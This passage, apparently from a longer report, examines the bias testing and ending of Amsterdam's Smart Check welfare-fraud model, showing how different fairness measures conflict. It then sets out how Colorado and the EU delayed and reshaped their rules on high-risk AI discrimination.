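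The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

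### Four measures of the same model

In the first serious test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Hiring audits compare how often groups are selected, using the impact ratio, but Amsterdam was more interested in how often the model was wrong. There are several ways to count that. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

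| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share flagged | How much of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who need no investigation, how many does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, how many need no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

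The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants and the fourth shows a bias against Dutch applicants, although all four rows are for the same model. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate was a better measure of the model's efficiency than of harm to vulnerable groups.

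The figures also imply that the people who labelled these data judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants to be "investigation-worthy". This difference makes the measures conflict.

### Why the measures conflict

The table compares three models that a city might use, applied to two invented groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 40 applications contain errors, and in group B, 20 do. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, or 100% minus the false discovery rate.

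| Model | Group | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | False positive rate | Share of errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 20 | 20 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | B | 10 | 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | A | 20 | 15 | 57% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | B | 10 | 20 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | A | 9 | 6 | 60% | 10% | 22.5% |
| 3 | B | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 60% |

Model 1 finds half the errors in each group, and its flags are equally reliable for both, but an honest applicant in group A is almost three times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Model 2 flags honest applicants in both groups at the same rate, but its flags are much less reliable for group B. Model 3 equalizes both the reliability of flags (precision) and the rate at which honest applicants are flagged (the false positive rate). However, it misses most of the errors in group A while finding most of those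 in group B, so people who made the same mistake face very different chances of an investigation.

The arithmetic behind the table is a single equation, in which p is the share of a group's applications that contain errors:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of errors found

If precision and the share of errors found are the same for both groups, the false positive rate must differ whenever the underlying error rate, p, differs. The only exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly and one that finds no errors. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal underlying rates, a given score cannot correspond to the same probability in both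 groups if people with the same outcome also receive the same average score in both groups.

Both papers took up a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that journalists at ProPublica found the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

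Amsterdam's chosen measure can be equal for two groups even when honest people in one are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the city wrongly flagged ten people in each invented group, the false positive share would be 10% in both. But group A has only 60 honest applicants and group B has 80, so an honest person in group A would run the greater risk.

Mathematics cannot determine which of these inequalities matters most. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts adds that even after a developer picks a target, such as selecting equal numbers of men and women, there are "a billion ways to achieve that". Some of them may have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equality.

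### Reweighting the data

By the city's measure, the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city had tested its caseworkers in the same way, which governments rarely do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

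To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. A developer can count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among the people without the label, each Western case then counts as 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25. In the weighted data, half of each group is labelled investigation-worthy, which weakens the link the model can learn between signs of a non-Western nationality and the label.

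The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between men and women remained because the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Lighthouse Reports argues that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The theorems do not support so strong a claim. They rule out perfect equality on every measure, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once. Reweighting does not make a model more accurate, though, so some trade-off was likely here.

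Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The coming pilot would be too small to rule that out, because eight yes-or-no traits make 256 combinations and it would cover an average of about six applications for each.

The city was satisfied with the model. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and according to the register entry, it treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

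### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The biases came back, mostly in reverse:

| Comparison | Caseworkers | Original model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
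| Nationality | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more | Non-Dutch wrongly flagged about 30% more | Roughly equal | Dutch wrongly flagged more |
| Sex | Women wrongly flagged more | Men wrongly flagged 14% more | Men still wrongly flagged more | Women wrongly flagged 22% more |
| Parenthood | Not tested | Parents wrongly flagged more | Gap grew | Parents wrongly flagged more |

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The correction may have gone too far, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance could also have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% excess would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged. On the significance test used for hiring audits, that gap scores 1.4, below the conventional cut-off of 1.96. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men, the same 22% excess would score 2.8 and be hard to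 attribute to chance.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The city reports on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing because they published their tests and aggregate results, while the city's summary gives no figures. Even so, the comparison with caseworkers is weak because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced their screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with at the time. The MIT Technology Review article, however, describes a human reviewing the same applications.

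The model probably flagged too many people because of its training data. Over half the cases in that data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model that learns from such data overestimates everyone's risk. If 7% of real applications needed investigation, an application that the model scored at 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of needing it. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the bias.

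The journalists could check all this even though privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records. They sent the city their tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as its reporters know. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. A similar arrangement would greatly help the plaintiffs suing Workday in *Mobley*.

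### Whether stopping was a success

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. But he could not say for certain that it was not discriminating, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city council backed him the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

The safeguards arguably worked. The city set conditions in advance, tested the model in a limited pilot and dropped it when it failed, after 1,600 applications. The childcare scandal, by contrast, went on for years. The project met all three tests of accountability to some degree, since the alderman answered for it, outsiders could check it and failure ended it. But much of this depended on goodwill. The EU's duties for public-sector AI did not yet apply, and city council members learned of the pilot only in the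 month it was due to start.

Stopping the project also sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this a decision in itself, and the ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why AI should meet a higher standard than people. A 2024 draft letter from the City of Amsterdam to councillors lists the protections in the human process: a second employee checks each decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Neither protection would show whether caseworkers still needlessly investigate more women than men. The city has promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

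The other view is that the city should never have attempted Smart Check. De Zwart thinks Amsterdam used every available responsible AI tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", because a government should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. This objection only partly applies to Smart Check, since the model estimated whether an application already contained errors. His stronger objection is that the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and wants authorities to stop using it now, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow it under strict conditions. One of these is the exclusion of protected characteristics, but Smart Check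 excluded them and still produced unequal results.

The pilot supports de Zwart's second objection more than it supports a general ban. Smart Check offered no clear gain to weigh against the harm. If it had clearly outperformed the caseworkers while treating some groups worse, the city would have faced a hard choice. The Participation Council had raised the question of proportionality more than a year before the pilot. Testing the caseworkers was still worthwhile, and the city could do that again without a model. It could also investigate a small random sample of applications to learn how common errors are in each group.

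### Benefit systems elsewhere

Few governments have been as open as Amsterdam. France's social security agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, finds that independent evaluations of AI systems used by governments are still scarce.

Sweden's social insurance agency had a procedure for checking fairness, but Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* dismisses it as "self-serving". The investigation found that the agency's model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, and those with lower incomes or no degree more often than others. Amsterdam's willingness to publish several measures of fairness is especially useful because an agency that picks its own definition can pick one that its model meets.

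Checking who gets investigated is also not enough. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) reported on an internal analysis at UWV, the Dutch benefits agency. The agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, and the board had known of the analysis since December. A bias test that covers only the selection of cases would miss a difference in the size of the fines.

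De Zwart has suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The national benefits service already uses an algorithm that is meant to help people. Since 2022 the service has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. But in May 2025 the Dutch Court of Audit found serious flaws, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). Staff who look for misuse could read the advisers' notes, so parents who accepted help may have given the service evidence against themselves. The service was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

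## Colorado's and the EU's delayed rules on high-risk AI

Amsterdam measured its model's bias voluntarily. In 2024, Colorado and the EU passed general laws that would have required similar checks from 2026, for private companies as well as public bodies. Nobody has enforced either set of duties. Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027, and the EU postponed its main duties until 2 December 2027.

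### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination.

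Reasonable care is the standard in ordinary negligence cases. A company that took sensible precautions would not break the law merely because its tool disadvantaged one group. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that followed certain steps also gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which the attorney general would have to disprove. Deployers could earn the same presumption.

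According to HR Dive, deployers mainly had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment of each system, repeated every year and within 90 days of any modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, any known risk of discrimination, and what the company had done about it. Companies would have to tell applicants in advance that AI was involved, and give anyone they turned down the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. The attorney general could demand to see an assessment, but the company did not have to publish it, and the law gave rejected applicants no new right to sue.

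### From postponement to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, National Law Review reports. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. At a special session in August 2025, the legislature delayed it to June 2026, according to StateScoop.

In April 2026 xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block Colorado's law, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the department in asking for a pause because the legislature might rewrite the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. His order protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

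Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about over-regulation, and cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement that month to delay its own AI rules.

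The new act does not repeal the 2024 law until 1 January 2027, when almost all of its other provisions also take effect. Read literally, this means the 2024 duties began on 30 June 2026 and are still in force in December, although ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the old law as scrapped before it could take effect. The difference has mattered little in practice, because of Chung's order and because Weiser said he would not enforce the old law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

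### What Colorado requires from January

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the earlier duty of care, risk programme and impact assessments. It covers mostly the same fields and applies to software that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Colorado's act would probably cover an employer that gives a score slightly less weight than the interview, but New York City's law would not.

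Most of the remaining duties concern disclosure. A person who is turned down can also have the decision reviewed by someone who has the authority to override it, looks at the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". These requirements are a sensible way to keep reviewers from simply following biased recommendations. But the company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only if the applicant asks for it.

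The new act may help people who sue for discrimination under existing Colorado law. It confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable, whereas the judge in *Mobley* had to work out from the word "agent" whether a vendor could be. Courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer. A developer is responsible only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, and it cannot use a contract to pass liability for its own acts to its customer. Plaintiffs will still struggle to find evidence, because no company has to produce a bias test.

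Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one full-time employee.

He must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The August draft, which Byte Back (2026) summarises, extends duties to "midstream" developers and specifies what a meaningful human review involves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could delay the start, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

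### The EU's high-risk duties

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so they would cover a model like Smart Check. The annex has no general heading for private renting.

A provider must run a risk-management process from design through use, identifying risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them and testing the result. Its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and it must check them for bias that could lead to discrimination. Amsterdam's training data would have been hard to defend on this point, because it greatly over-represented cases worth investigating.

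The system must also log events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what it did, and deployers must keep those logs for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it or stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to someone competent and trained.

To check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, a developer must know or estimate people's ethnicity. EU data protection law normally forbids processing this data, but the AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems when the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep it from other companies and delete it once the bias is corrected. Age and sex are not specially protected in this way, so testing for age or sex bias does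 not need the exception.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who could be harmed and how, explain what they would do about it, and notify the authority of the results. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers, but not to an ordinary private employer that screens job applicants.

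All these duties were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the same amendment that banned nudification tools, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text from the Official Journal, which published it on 24 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

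The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to release tools that may never have to comply. A privately used system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

### One credit score under both laws

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that predicts whether borrowers will repay. An online lender uses it and refuses a loan to a 62-year-old woman. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment among the uses with a later deadline, and Colorado's act covers lending too. If the tool is new enough for the EU's duties to apply, the two companies would have to produce these documents:

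| Who produces it, and when | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | EU, from 2 December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software firm, for the lender | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for human review | Instructions for use, including accuracy, known risks and human oversight |
| Software firm, for the authorities | Records that demonstrate compliance, kept for three years | Technical documentation on risks, data and testing; a declaration of conformity; an entry in an EU database |
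| Lender, before it first uses the tool | No assessment | A fundamental-rights impact assessment |
| Lender, before the decision | A notice that it uses the tool, which can be a public posting | A notice to the applicant that it uses high-risk AI |
| Lender, after the refusal | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the tool's role, her rights, and how to find out what data it used | On request, an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision |

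Colorado's 2024 law would have added a yearly impact assessment to lenders' duties. Federal credit law already requires American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and Colorado lets them combine that notice with the state's own if the combined notice satisfies both laws.

The borrower might learn that her credit history was too short, but neither law entitles her to know how often the tool refuses people over 60. In Colorado, no company has to calculate that figure. In the EU, the software firm should have looked for such a pattern and documented its work, but that documentation is for regulators. The firm also certifies its own compliance, because the AI Act does not require an outside examiner for credit scoring.

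In the meantime, existing data protection rules on automated decisions give European borrowers some protection. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the German credit agency SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily, so the rules apply to such scores. They are more useful for challenging an individual refusal than for finding a pattern across thousands of refusals.

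### The federal turn

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact rules, which he wanted to eliminate as far as the law allows. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private suits such as *Mobley* can continue. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending complaints based solely on disparate impact by the end of that September. Workers who cannot afford a lawyer have therefore lost the help, with such complaints, of the agency most likely to obtain an employer's data.

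A second order, in December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for a bill that would override state laws. It criticised Colorado's law by name, on the grounds that the ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. The bill was not supposed to override state child-safety laws, but that exception covers only the bill and does not stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law.

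*xAI v. Weiser* was the administration's first court case against a state's AI regulation. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. xAI and the department also argued that the law violated developers' freedom of speech. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) describe the case as part of a year-long campaign against state rules that the administration thinks could make the country lose the AI race.

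The equal-protection argument has some force, since a company worried about disparities might adjust people's scores by race, which is itself discrimination. But a duty to look for disparities and consider less harmful alternatives does not require such adjustments. The replacement act contains neither that duty nor the diversity exemption, so most of what the argument objected to is gone. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal still cited the 2024 law in July, two months after legislators voted to repeal it.

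Congress has considered several ways to override state AI laws but had not passed any by late October. In June the White House offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas in exchange for a block on state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). The same month, a House Democrat and a House Republican proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). McDaniel found legislators more willing to regulate but expected the process to be slow (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026).

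### The arguments over delay

The EU delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. Without one, it has to guess what "sufficiently representative" data means and may have to redo the work later. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the legislature's reasons, which also include delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to when the standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument for another delay.

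In Colorado, businesses want more time even for the narrower law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Weiser has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and that Weiser's department has not estimated what compliance will cost. Both complaints are fair, particularly where small firms are concerned. According to Alston & Bird, the new law lacks the 2024 law's exemption for small deployers.

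Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups also fear conflicts with existing laws. Zweifel-Keegan's comparison with California illustrates the problem. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions cover only larger businesses, and only tools that decide without real human involvement. They would not cover a lender whose staff properly review every score, but Colorado's rules could. These differences cost money, but a company can usually deal with them by meeting the stricter rule in both states.

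Opponents of delay argue that AI systems already score people. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities warned that postponement could weaken protections for fundamental rights while AI was developing quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. In Colorado, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay urged Weiser in October to strengthen his draft rules.

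The data protection authorities' compromise seems better than what the EU adopted. Missing standards are a good reason to delay judging whether a dataset is representative enough, but not to delay telling borrowers that software scored them or asking benefits offices to record whom their models might harm.

### Whether child safety has moved ahead

Colorado passed a chatbot law in the same session that it narrowed its discrimination law. The chatbot law requires companies to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The EU regulation that postponed high-risk duties also banned tools for making child abuse material. These measures, the exception in Trump's December order,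 and the new chatbot laws in California and New York indicate that protecting children has more political support than preventing discrimination. Levy describes states pressing ahead with protections for children while Congress does little.

Some rules against AI discrimination are already in force. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers when they use it. California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new act, though they are not mainly about discrimination. Child-safety rules also face delays. Most of Adam's Law starts in July 2027, and its first audits are not due until 2029.

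The biggest setbacks were to rules requiring companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. California and Illinois instead extended existing discrimination law to new software, which is easier to defend politically and needs no technical standard. But that approach depends largely on rejected applicants or state agencies getting the data to prove a disparity, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* are still trying to do.
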